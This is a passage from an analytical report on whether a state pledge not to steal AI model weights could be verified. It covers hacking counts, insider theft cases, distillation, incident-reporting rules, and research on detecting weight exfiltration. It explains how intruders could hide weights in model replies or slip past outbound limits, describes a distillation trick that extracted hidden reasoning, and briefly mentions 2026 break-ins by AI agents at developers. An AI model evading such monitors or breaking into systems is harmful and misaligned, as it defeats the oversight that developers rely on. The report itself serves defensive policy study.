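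For anyone relying on the pledge, the worst explanation is that the hackers had become harder to detect. FireEye could count only intrusions that it found and attributed to one of the 72 groups it tracked. It described one group that had used the same tools from 2009 until late 2014, when a public report exposed one of the tools. The group then adopted replacements, some with features designed to avoid detection. FireEye was able to follow this group through the change, but a group that changed everything at once would have disappeared from the count, even if its intrusions had continued as before.

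More than one of these explanations could be true at once, and the count can't separate them. The number of intrusions FireEye saw is the true number multiplied by the share it could find and recognise. A 90% fall in the number it saw could mean that there were 90% fewer intrusions, or that the number of intrusions and the share FireEye could see had each fallen by about two-thirds (0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.10). In the second case, China would still have been carrying out about a third as many intrusions as before.

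FireEye's report contains evidence against both coordinated concealment and complete compliance. An order from the top to conceal the hacking would presumably have changed all the groups at about the same time, but FireEye saw no coordinated shift in how they worked. One group kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016 with exactly the same tools and servers. That is also hard to reconcile with complete compliance, unless the group was acting without the government's support. FireEye doubted that Beijing gave all 72 groups the same direction, and noted that China's hackers included contractors, patriotic volunteers and even criminals.

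The case of the American software company in the table shows how hard it is to tell from a single intrusion whether the pledge was kept. The same group had entered the company in December 2012 and returned in 2014, when it packaged data on navigation projects, probably to steal it. When it came back after the pledge, it looked at files from the same project, but FireEye did not see it take anything. The group may have had new orders, or it may only have been checking whether the files had changed.

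Repeating the count a few years later would have been a good test of whether the hackers had stopped or were only hiding. If they were hiding, more intrusions from 2015 and 2016 should have come to light, raising the figures for those months. Otherwise, the figures would have stayed low.

### The assessments after 2016

In June 2016, nine months after the pledge, a senior US official told Reuters that the government was not ready to declare that China was fully complying. "We are still doing an assessment," the official said, adding that it would take FireEye's findings into account. The official also said that the latest talks with China on the details of the agreement had gone well. If a judgment about a stolen AI model took this long, the model might be out of date by then.

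CrowdStrike's *An End to “Smash-and-Grab” and a Move to More Targeted Approaches* reported that hackers associated with China had stepped up their operations during 2017. CrowdStrike ranked China as the most active state in its data for the first half of 2018. This fits the reorganisation theory, but also the possibility that China kept its promise only while relations were good. Neither statement shows whether China broke the pledge, because both cover all Chinese hacking, including the government espionage that the pledge permitted.

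American agencies later described Chinese state hackers as increasingly sophisticated. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, wrote in a joint advisory with the FBI and the National Security Agency that the hackers keep up with security specialists' practices and hide behind a changing series of rented servers. The targets included economic organisations as well as political and military ones. The agencies were again warning defenders about methods, and their advisory gave little indication of whether China was stealing for its companies.

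Current figures have the same ambiguity. CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* (2026) attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies to groups linked to China, and 47% of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions in the sector to a North Korean group. These add up to more than 100%, so the two percentages must describe different sets of cases. CrowdStrike says the China-linked groups steal technology to serve Beijing's AI ambitions, which is close to what a no-theft pledge would forbid. But a share of intrusions can't show whether the number is rising, and a government would want to see the evidence about purpose before making a complaint.

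### What outsiders could see, and what they could publish

Security firms and cloud providers noticed intrusions that victims had missed. Microsoft identified almost all the victims of Storm-0558, and companies that had never suspected BRICKSTORM found it with Mandiant's help. These cases count against the ceiling argument, at least for hackers who attack many organisations, because a firm with hundreds of clients can recognise at one company what it first saw at another.

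Each firm could see only some intrusions, though. FireEye warned that how much it could see in each region depended on its customer base there. CrowdStrike could monitor only computers that ran its software. A state that knew which companies used neither firm could have targeted them to lower its risk of being caught.

Pooling CrowdStrike's and FireEye's evidence would have been of limited help. Both firms described victims by industry instead of naming them, as security firms usually do to protect clients, so outsiders could not tell whether any company was on both lists. Even with the names, a capture–recapture estimate would have been unreliable. Few companies buy the same protection from two competitors, so the lists would have overlapped very little, and the small overlap would have inflated the estimate of undiscovered intrusions.

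Anonymity helped in monitoring the pledge because the public and both governments learned of the reported intrusions within three weeks, without the seven companies in CrowdStrike's announcement having to come forward. After Operation Aurora, nearly all the victims had left it to Google to accuse China. But anonymity also made CrowdStrike's accusation easy to dismiss, because China could not investigate an intrusion at an unnamed company and nobody outside CrowdStrike could check the claim.

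Intelligence services, by contrast, may know more than they can reveal. When Mandiant published its report on the Chinese army unit in February 2013, Mike Rogers, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said it was "completely consistent" with what his committee had been seeing for some time. Officials had discussed the thefts for years without convincing the wider public. According to FireEye, a private company's evidence probably gave the government the political support it needed to confront China. That advantage soon faded when Edward Snowden leaked documents about America's own spying.

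China responded to the 2013 evidence by calling accusations based on preliminary results irresponsible and unprofessional. At the 2015 press conference, Xi invited the United States to raise its concerns through existing channels and promised to take any information seriously. This offer is awkward for an intelligence agency that learned of a theft by reading the thief's messages, because sharing the proof would reveal that it could read them. The thief would change its methods, and the agency might miss the next theft. The agency may reasonably decide to keep quiet, in which case no complaint follows even though someone on the defending side noticed the violation.

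Criminal charges are one way to publish evidence, because prosecutors have to describe what they believe happened. The 2014 indictment named U.S. Steel, Alcoa and Westinghouse among the victims, and the decline in FireEye's count began around then. If the charges helped cause the decline, publicity can deter theft even without inspections. A drawback of publicity is that hackers replace the tools that investigators expose, as in FireEye's example from 2014.

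Outsiders would have fewer chances to detect a theft of model weights than they had with these campaigns. Only a handful of companies lead AI development, so a state could break into one with tools and servers it had never used elsewhere and would not use again. A security firm might not recognise them, and a second victim would be unlikely to raise the alarm. Detection would then depend more on the developer's own staff than it did in the Microsoft case, unless an intelligence agency happened to be watching the thief.

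## Thefts and break-ins at AI developers

If a developer's own staff are the people most likely to notice a theft of weights, their record matters, but little of it is public. Apart from the 2026 break-ins by testers and stray agents, the known cases are an intrusion at OpenAI, a few engineers who copied their employers' files, and several campaigns in which outsiders trained their own models on the answers of a developer's models. As of December 2026, no leading developer appears to have confirmed that anyone broke in and stole its model weights.

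### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times broke the news in July 2024, after two people familiar with the incident spoke to it anonymously. The Star reprinted the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

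Nobody has made public who discovered the intrusion or exactly when. Since the hacker got in early in the year and the staff heard about it in April, the dwell time can't have been much more than four months. The public learned of the intrusion about 15 months after the staff did.

The executives had two reasons for keeping quiet, according to the two people. The hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners, and the executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security. They may have been right, but a company can usually see only what an intruder did on its own systems, while the FBI or an intelligence agency might have recognised the same servers or tools from another case. OpenAI judged for itself that no state was involved, so it didn't tell the agencies that could have checked that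 judgment. A developer that did the same under a no-theft pledge could unintentionally hide a violation.

A no-theft pledge ought to cover this kind of theft, because staff discussions of how a model works can save a rival months of failed experiments, even if the rival never obtains the weights.

Developers were less worried about theft then. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in 2024 that it would probably not be hugely harmful if someone else owned the company's latest technology. Some OpenAI employees disagreed about the risk. After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager there, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him, by his account for leaking other information, and he alluded to the intrusion on a podcast. OpenAI said his security concerns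 had not led to his departure. The public might still not know about the intrusion if insiders had not talked about it.

### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sets out detailed allegations about what he took and when Google noticed. A jury later convicted him of stealing the trade secrets.

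Ding's job gave him permission to read the files. From 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023, he copied text from them into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded these to a personal Google Cloud account. The material described Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. It included no model weights, as far as the charges show.

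Google's security was reasonable by ordinary standards. The company logged file transfers, used software and analysts to look for suspicious activity, and limited the network access of employees who travelled to China. An alarm was supposed to go off if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another. Ding evaded these measures for almost a year, probably because a PDF made from personal notes didn't look like a copy of a confidential file.

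Google's monitoring did eventually detect a different upload. On 2 December 2023, while he was in China, Ding sent more files to a second personal account, and an investigator questioned him about it on 8 December. Ding said that he had wanted evidence of his work, promised that he wasn't planning to leave, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier files, and Google did not find them.

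Ding then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January and resigned on 26 December. Around 29 December, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing a month earlier as chief executive of a Chinese startup called Zhisuan. This prompted the company to cut off his access and search his network activity history, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days in December when Ding was in China.

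By then, 587 days had passed since the first upload and 241 since the last one in the series. The detection source is hard to classify. Google's staff found the files in the company's logs, which makes the discovery internal, but they searched because of news about a conference on another continent. The indictment doesn't explain how that news reached them. If someone outside the company told them, this is another case of an outsider helping the victim detect a theft it had missed, though the outsider may not have known about the theft.

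A spy working for a ministry would not need to pitch to investors, as Ding did at the conference. Google might have checked his records even if he had not, because he was leaving, but it had already questioned him that month and accepted his explanation.

Google found Ding's first series of uploads because it still had upload records from 19 months earlier. If it had kept them for only the standard 90 days, they would have begun on 30 September 2023, almost five months after he finished that series, and Google would have found only the December files.

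The incomplete discovery on 8 December may also have done some harm. Ding kept his network access for three more weeks. That month he also moved the documents from his cloud account to his own laptop, "as the walls began to close in on him", according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Investigators could get the files with a warrant while they were in a Google Cloud account, and the FBI did so on 13 January 2024. A thief who had been warned, and had somewhere abroad to send the files, could have put every later copy out of investigators' reach.

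Prosecutors' count of the files kept changing even though they had the account. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) listed more than 500. The 2025 version listed more than 1,000, and the figure given at a hearing after the trial was 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages. Part of the increase may reflect which files prosecutors chose to include. Still, it would be unwise to rely on a first estimate of what a thief took.

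The case moved quickly once Google understood what had happened. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his flight, and arrested him on 6 March, 655 days after the first upload. The charges became public the same day.

### What the courts could prove about China

In January 2026, a jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). His lawyers had argued that the documents weren't trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's rules for employees into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

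A conviction for economic espionage, unlike one for theft, requires proof that the thief intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would, and this difference matters for a pledge. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions for insufficient evidence of this but let the seven for theft stand, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing his conviction.

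Prosecutors had evidence that Ding hoped to work with the Chinese state. In November 2023 he sent colleagues a presentation that cited government policy on AI. The next month he prepared an application to a state talent programme, saying his product would help China reach an international level of computing power. An internal memo described plans to sell to government agencies and universities. But this all came months after the thefts he was charged with, which ended in spring 2023, and Judge Chhabria would not infer from it what Ding had intended earlier. Chhabria also found no indication at the trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

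Investigators had the stolen files, Ding's e-mails and travel dates, his devices and a cooperative victim, and they will rarely have better evidence than this. They could prove the theft but not a link to a government. There may have been no link, in which case China would not have broken a no-theft pledge. But American prosecutors describe talent programmes like the one in this case as paying people to bring back knowledge from abroad, so the drafters of a pledge would have to decide whether a state that rewards thieves afterwards has helped them to steal.

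A government can act on less proof than a criminal court needs. In October, two months after the acquittal, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* describes them as his business network. The United States could sanction companies without deciding whether Beijing was responsible, but it would have to decide that to accuse Beijing of breaking its pledge. China could also quote an American judge, Chhabria, who said in April 2025 that he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if another country had been involved (Law360, *USA v. Ding*).

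### An engineer at xAI

A later case of alleged insider theft was discovered faster. In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in federal court in California. According to xAI's complaint, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop in late July and resigned a few days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. He renamed and compressed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. xAI found it by reviewing its security software's logs, and by 14 August had confronted Li, who admitted taking files. These are xAI's allegations, and the company did not accuse Li of working for a state.

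| | OpenAI's forum | Ding at Google | Li at xAI (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Early 2023 | 21 May 2022 | Late July 2025 |
| Discovery | By April 2023 | About 29 December 2023 | By 14 August 2025 |
| Who discovered it | Not public | Google, after news of his startup | xAI, from its own logs |
| Made public | July 2024, by the press | March 2024, by prosecutors | August 2025, by xAI's lawsuit |

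xAI needed less than three weeks, compared with Google's 19 months. The difference could lie in the companies' monitoring, but Li also left within days of copying the files, and a departing engineer gives a security team an obvious reason to check the logs. Ding stayed in his job for eight months after the last of his early uploads. A patient spy would presumably do the same.

In both insider cases, the company's defences failed to stop the files from leaving. Insiders may be overrepresented in the public record, because a company can sue a former employee whose name and address it knows, and the court papers then become public. If the thief is an unidentified hacker in another country, the company has nobody to sue and can keep the matter private, as OpenAI did in 2023.

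### Why no confirmed theft of weights has come to light

In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. In both cases, the weights came from people the developer had trusted with them, and the leak became known because the files appeared online, whereas a state that stole weights would keep them to itself.

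The lack of a confirmed theft could mean that nobody has tried seriously, that the developers' defences have held, or that a theft succeeded and never became public. The record helps a little in choosing between these. Suppose, for illustration, that someone notices half of all thefts of weights and that one in five of the noticed thefts becomes public. Each theft then has a 10% chance of becoming known. If *T* thefts had taken place, the chance of hearing about none of them would be

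0.9ᵀ

This probability is 59% for five thefts, 35% for ten and 4% for thirty. On these assumptions, the silence is good evidence against dozens of thefts but very weak evidence against a handful. Even one theft of the best model at the right moment could be enough to undermine a no-theft pledge.

The one-in-five estimate may be too high or too low. Most of the 30 or so victims of Operation Aurora kept quiet, and so did OpenAI in 2023. But OpenAI and Anthropic both published embarrassing accounts of break-ins by their own agents in 2026, so developers may have become more open. The most recent period is the least informative because thefts can take a long time to discover. If a theft of weights took as long to discover as the average BRICKSTORM intrusion, one in the summer of 2026 would not be discovered until the second half of 2027.

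The lack of reported weight thefts also doesn't show that weights are hard to steal. A foreign developer can download open models for free and train its own on the outputs of closed ones, so its government may have judged a break-in unnecessary so far. That could change if closed models became much better than the rest.

### Jacob Coxon's claim about spies

In October 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on a podcast that China already had spies inside both companies. When asked, he said he was "90% sure", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September, publicly warning that both companies were developing AI irresponsibly.

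He gave little evidence for the figure. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro* (2026), he said that people inside the companies talked about spies, sometimes as a joke. He named nobody, objected to suspecting people because of their nationality, and acknowledged that he wasn't a specialist in security procedures. World Journal's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, which relays a report by the South China Morning Post, notes that he offered no proof and that the technology-policy specialist Paul Triolo called the claim very irresponsible. None of these three reports includes a reply from OpenAI or Anthropic.

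Coxon's 90% is therefore an opinion, but it has some value. He worked on training models for three years, so he probably had some idea of how easily a colleague could reach valuable material. He probably knew much less about what the security teams had investigated, and they are unlikely to have told him about a suspected spy. The jokes show that employees found the idea of a spy plausible. It is plausible, because North Korean workers with false identities have kept remote jobs at other companies for more than a year.

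A spy's presence also doesn't mean that a theft has occurred, since someone on the staff might report on plans and personalities for years without accessing the model weights. Neither company has publicly identified a spy. That could be because Coxon is wrong, or because the companies haven't found one or have chosen not to announce it.

Coxon complained that the companies don't run background checks on people who work on what could become a superweapon, and he wants stricter vetting. Stricter vetting might catch an applicant with a false identity, but it probably would not have caught Ding. Google hired him in 2019, three years before he began copying files, and the first job offer from a Chinese startup mentioned in the indictment came in June 2022. Vetting also has legal limits. The Star reported that federal and California law prevent OpenAI from refusing to employ people because of their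 nationality. Rechecking current staff every few years, as governments do with people who handle secrets, would address cases like Ding's more directly.

### Distillation is easier to see

Far more is publicly known about distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of another company's model. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI said in September 2026 that AI companies based in China were distilling leading American models. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. People disagree about whether distillation is theft, since the answers come from a service that the developer offers to customers.

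OpenAI has published the most specific account, which Asianet Newsable summarised. OpenAI says one campaign began on 1 July 2026. The operators wanted the model's hidden reasoning, which the model produces before it answers and OpenAI doesn't show to customers. In one technique, they copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation, pasted it into another and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out. They did not break the encryption or get into a database. Activity was low at first and surged in late July. OpenAI says it disrupted the campaign.

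Every step of this went through OpenAI's own service, so OpenAI could later search its records and name the day it began. Microsoft, by contrast, still didn't know when it had lost its signing key almost a year after the key's misuse came to light. Distilling a model also requires repeated access, because a useful training set needs a great many answers, and the operators become easier to notice as they collect more. But a thief who copies the weights needs access only until the transfer is finished.

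Detection still wasn't guaranteed, since the campaign had been running for several weeks by the time of the surge and might have lasted longer if the operators had kept the volume low. OpenAI hasn't made clear which day it first noticed them, so the delay in detection can't be calculated.

Complete logs didn't establish who was responsible, either. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot AI, but couldn't tell whether all the operators belonged to the same group. The association with Moonshot also doesn't show that a government ordered the activity.

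Developers can detect distillation much more easily than quiet copying of model weights, so distillation would dominate the public record even if both were equally common. The number of known distillation campaigns therefore doesn't show that foreign developers rely on distillation and don't steal weights.

### When a developer has to report a theft

OpenAI shared its findings about the distillation campaign with the government and, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, with other developers. It wanted help against a competitor, but victims won't always want to disclose what happened, so a pledge can't depend on their willingness to do so. California, New York and the European Union now have some reporting rules for AI developers.

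California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their exfiltration, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the law doesn't require a developer to report a theft it has detected if nobody was hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have covered the theft of weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments brought the act's definition close to California's, though the act has a shorter deadline.

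The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to what a pledge would need. It is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including exfiltration of model weights, to the European Commission's AI Office.

| Rule | Does a theft of weights count? | When the clock starts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
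| SB 53 (California) | Only if it leads to death or injury | When the developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much as in California | When the developer learns of the incident or has reason to believe it happened | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Yes, as a serious breach | When the developer becomes aware of it | 5 days for a first report |

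All three reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident, so an unnoticed theft triggers no report. Signatories to the EU code are expected to look for incidents, for example through news reports and tips from users, but these would be unlikely to reveal a secret copy of the weights.

In the hypothetical case involving the contractor's password, the server company calls the developer on 2 June. Under the EU code, the developer would have to send its first report by 7 June, 75 days after the thief finished copying, but it would not have to report the theft to California.

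The rules also leave out much of what a pledge would protect. The hacker at OpenAI took descriptions of designs, and Ding took plans for chips and data centres. Neither California nor New York would have required the developers to report these thefts, and it is doubtful that either theft would count as a serious breach under the EU code, which focuses on the model itself. If a government stole a developer's code and training methods, the two state laws would not require the developer to report the theft, however quickly it noticed.

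Companies listed on an American stock exchange must also disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to shareholders. This rule already applies to Google's parent company, and it would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic once they go public, which both are moving towards. The theft of a company's best model would probably be material. But this deadline, too, applies only after the company has found the incident and judged its importance, and the US attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security.

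A report can also go to a government other than the one that needs to act on it. Under the EU code, European officials would learn of a theft from an American developer within days, but the US government, which would have to make the complaint to China, might find out only if the developer volunteered the information. California may pass the reports it receives to the federal government, but under its definition it would not receive reports of thefts that injured nobody.

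## Detection methods built for model weights

A theft of weights should be easier to notice than a theft of e-mail or code, because the files are very large and most employees never need to copy them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the servers that run a model do a narrow, predictable job, so unusual activity should stand out more than it would on an office network.

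Heavy legitimate use makes theft of the weights harder to detect. A popular model answers people all day, and every group of machines serving it needs a copy of the weights. The advantages weights offer for detection also don't extend to code and training methods, which a no-theft pledge would cover.

### Limits on outbound data

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun to restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these limits as preliminary. They can help in two ways: unusually heavy traffic can set off an alarm and a block, and a thief who keeps the traffic low enough to avoid the alarm needs more time:

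transfer time = file size / permitted rate

Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes, and the developer wants the transfer to take longer than 122 days, the median stay of the spies that Mandiant's clients and others detected in 2025. The amount that can leave unnoticed must then stay below

2,000 / 122 ≈ 16 gigabytes a day

In the invented case, the thief copied the weights between 18 and 24 March. For a file of this size, that would have meant about 286 gigabytes a day. Under a limit of 16 gigabytes, the copying would have gone on until the middle of July, and when the server company telephoned on 2 June, the thief would have had only about three-fifths of the file. (A thief who was still copying might have kept paying for the server, though, in which case the company would have had no reason to look at it.)

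The real margin may be much smaller because a thief could compress the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that weights could be compressed 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality. At 16 times, the 2 terabytes shrink to 125 gigabytes, and the limit would have to be about 1 gigabyte a day. The researchers confirmed the lower figure on a small model and did not fully evaluate the upper one. Both figures assume weights that start at 16 bits per number, so further compression would help a thief less if the developer already stores its weights more compactly.

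| Outflow that goes unnoticed | Time to move 2 terabytes | Time if compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB a day | 2 days | 3 hours |
| 100 GB a day | 20 days | 30 hours |
| 16 GB a day | 125 days | 8 days |
| 5 GB a day | 400 days | 25 days |
| 1 GB a day | 5.5 years | 125 days |

A limit gives the defenders more days in which to notice something, but they still have to notice it. If they have the same chance *q* of discovering the thief on each day of a transfer that lasts *T* days, the chance that they do so before it ends is

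1 − (1 − *q*)ᵀ

If an intruder has a 1% chance of being detected each day, the chance of detection is 71% over 122 days and 8% over eight days. Brown and colleagues assumed a daily chance of 0.1% in their model of such thefts, which would give about 11% over 122 days. Their figure is a guess, and they acknowledge that their model doesn't account for more active intruders being more likely to be detected.

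Mandiant's median leaves out undetected spies, so it doesn't provide a better value for *q*. A thief who needed 122 days and was no easier to detect than the spies in Mandiant's data would have at least an even chance of finishing.

Slowing the transfer still helps, because defenders who interrupt it may deny the thief most of the gain, as effective verification requires. This benefit is rare in other kinds of theft. Brown and colleagues treat an incomplete set of weights as far less valuable than a complete one, whereas someone who has copied half of a company's e-mails can read that half.

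Outbound limits work only on the network, and only if they cover all the ways out of it. They don't stop a dishonest employee from carrying the weights out on a drive. To make that harder, Anthropic requires anyone who needs access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.

### Checking what the model sends out

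A developer can tightly limit most traffic from its servers, but it can't hold back the replies customers are waiting for. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a service that sends a terabyte of text a day, about 60 times the limit of 16 gigabytes. An intruder who controlled the servers could try to hide pieces of the weights in those replies.

The researchers' defence relies on a model's replies being almost repeatable. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how likely each possible token is, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the developer records the seed, a second computer with the same model can repeat the calculation to determine which token the first one should have picked.

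The two computers don't agree perfectly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work. In the tests, rounding left about 2% of tokens undetermined. This limits how much an intruder can hide. A token with only one acceptable value carries no hidden information, and a token with two acceptable values carries at most one bit. If 2% of tokens have two acceptable values each, a reply can carry no more than

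0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token

on average. If nobody checked and the intruder could choose freely from a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, the maximum would be about 17 bits.

In the proposed system, the developer logs every prompt, reply and seed, and a separate verification server reruns a random sample of them. The security team investigates any large differences. Checking a reply takes much less computing than writing it, because the server can process the whole text at once. The sample can also be small. A terabyte a day is 500 million replies of 2 kilobytes each. If an intruder had altered 1% of them, checking one reply in 5,000 would turn up about 1,000 altered replies a day.

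Rinberg and colleagues tested the method with 500 prompts on openly available models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it limited the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5%, which would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200. At a terabyte of replies a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. This is a worst case that doesn't depend on the intruder's technique, so a real leak would probably be slower still. The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the abstract gives it as below one in 100 and the body of the paper as one in 10,000. The difference matters for a service that sends hundreds of millions of replies a day.

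In the 2-terabyte example, 0.5% of a terabyte is 5 gigabytes a day, well below the 16 gigabytes the developer was aiming for but above the 1 gigabyte it would need if the thief compressed the weights.

The result also depends on several assumptions about trust:

- the verification server is honest, and nobody can tamper with the logs
- nobody can predict or influence which replies it will check
- every reply that leaves the data centre belongs to a real prompt
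- the intruder has no other way to get data out, including physical theft.

A state intelligence service that had spent months inside the network might undermine some of these. The researchers acknowledge that a developer would have to protect the verification server from an attacker who had taken over its main servers, and they suggest keeping the verification server almost entirely disconnected from the network. They also say the method can't protect weights on its own.

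In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) studied a question earlier work had left open, which was how a security team should combine many small signs of trouble into one decision. They first tried the 2025 rule as an alarm that sounds at the first token it classes as dangerous. Over 250 replies, the alarm sounded for at least 98% of the honest streams on every model they tested.

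Arithmetic explains most of this. If 250 replies contain 200 tokens each, that makes 50,000 tokens. With one false alarm in 10,000 tokens, an honest stream would produce five on average, and its chance of producing none would be

0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

A rule that misclassifies very few tokens can still misclassify nearly every customer or server, and a security team would soon stop responding to its alerts.

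The new test instead keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when a reply contains differences that rounding rarely causes, and falls when it doesn't. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the sizes of these changes so that honest traffic should not raise the score on average, and they sound the alarm at 200. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that the chance of an honest stream ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring goes on. They allow another 0.5% for errors in measuring what honest traffic looks like, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%.

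The test raised no false alarms on four open models. It caught every simulated leak by an intruder who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies. When the intruder knew the seed, the results depended on the model and the speed of the leak. The test caught all the faster leaks on two models, almost none on a third, and none within 250 replies on the fourth. The researchers expect that leaking slowly enough to escape detection would delay a theft of weights but would not prevent the theft of small secrets.

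These figures come from 1,000 streams per test, but the researchers built the streams by resampling a limited set of replies, so the figures are much weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials would be. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the software stay as they were when the researchers measured honest traffic. A developer that updates its service every few weeks would have to repeat that measurement after each update. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers, but that doesn't show that Anthropic checks its own models this way.

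### Recognising a stolen model

If a theft succeeds, the developer may still be able to recognise its model when a copy turns up. It can hide a mark in the weights beforehand, known as a forensic watermark, or it can compare the suspect model with its own and look for shared features, known as a fingerprint. (Some researchers also use "fingerprint" for odd question-and-answer pairs that a developer trains into a model on purpose.)

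Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that holds a 128-bit message recording when and where the developer marked the copy. A developer could give each data centre a different message and change it every week. If a stolen copy surfaced, the message would show which data centre it came from and date the theft to within about a week. Microsoft never established when or how its signing key was stolen.

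Adding the mark took a tenth of a second. The researchers then trained the model further, as a thief might to adapt it. Fewer than 3% of the mark's bits changed, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. But the extra training used only 1.2 million tokens, and the researchers did not test whether the mark survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

Fingerprints also do well when nobody interferes with the model. In the tests in *CTCC* (2025), nearly all the methods recognised it more than 90% of the time. The results are more mixed after ordinary changes, such as storing the weights with fewer bits or training the model further:

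- *SIF* (2026) presents a method for models that handle both images and text. It still matched 99% of the time when the weights had 8 bits each and 88% when they had 4.
- *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested several methods on retrained versions of Meta's Llama 2. The paper's own fingerprint stayed almost identical in all of them, while two that rely on the weights themselves became clearly weaker in some.
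- *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) found its own method robust and two earlier ones not.

Each of these papers compares its own new method with rival methods, and the new one usually performs best, as one would expect. Independent tests might give lower figures.

False matches are a more serious problem for a pledge, because they could lead one government to falsely accuse another of theft. *SELF* (2025) reports that REEF, a leading fingerprint, often mistook independently developed models for copies. Even a low error rate can mislead investigators who check many models. Suppose a test detects every copy but also wrongly matches 1% of unrelated models. If investigators screen 1,000 new models and one is a copy, they will get about 11 matches, ten of them wrong. They would need other evidence, such as a watermark or signs of an intrusion, before accusing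 anyone.

Even a correct match would not prove that someone broke in to take the weights. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Qwen-2.5 14B, which Alibaba lets anyone download, and concluded that Huawei's model "may have been derived" from it. Huawei's AI laboratory denied this. Even if the paper is right, Huawei could have downloaded the weights, so the dispute is about licences and credit. With a closed model, a proven copy would show that the weights had leaked, but not whether a spy, a criminal or an employee took them, or whether the company using them knew where they came from.

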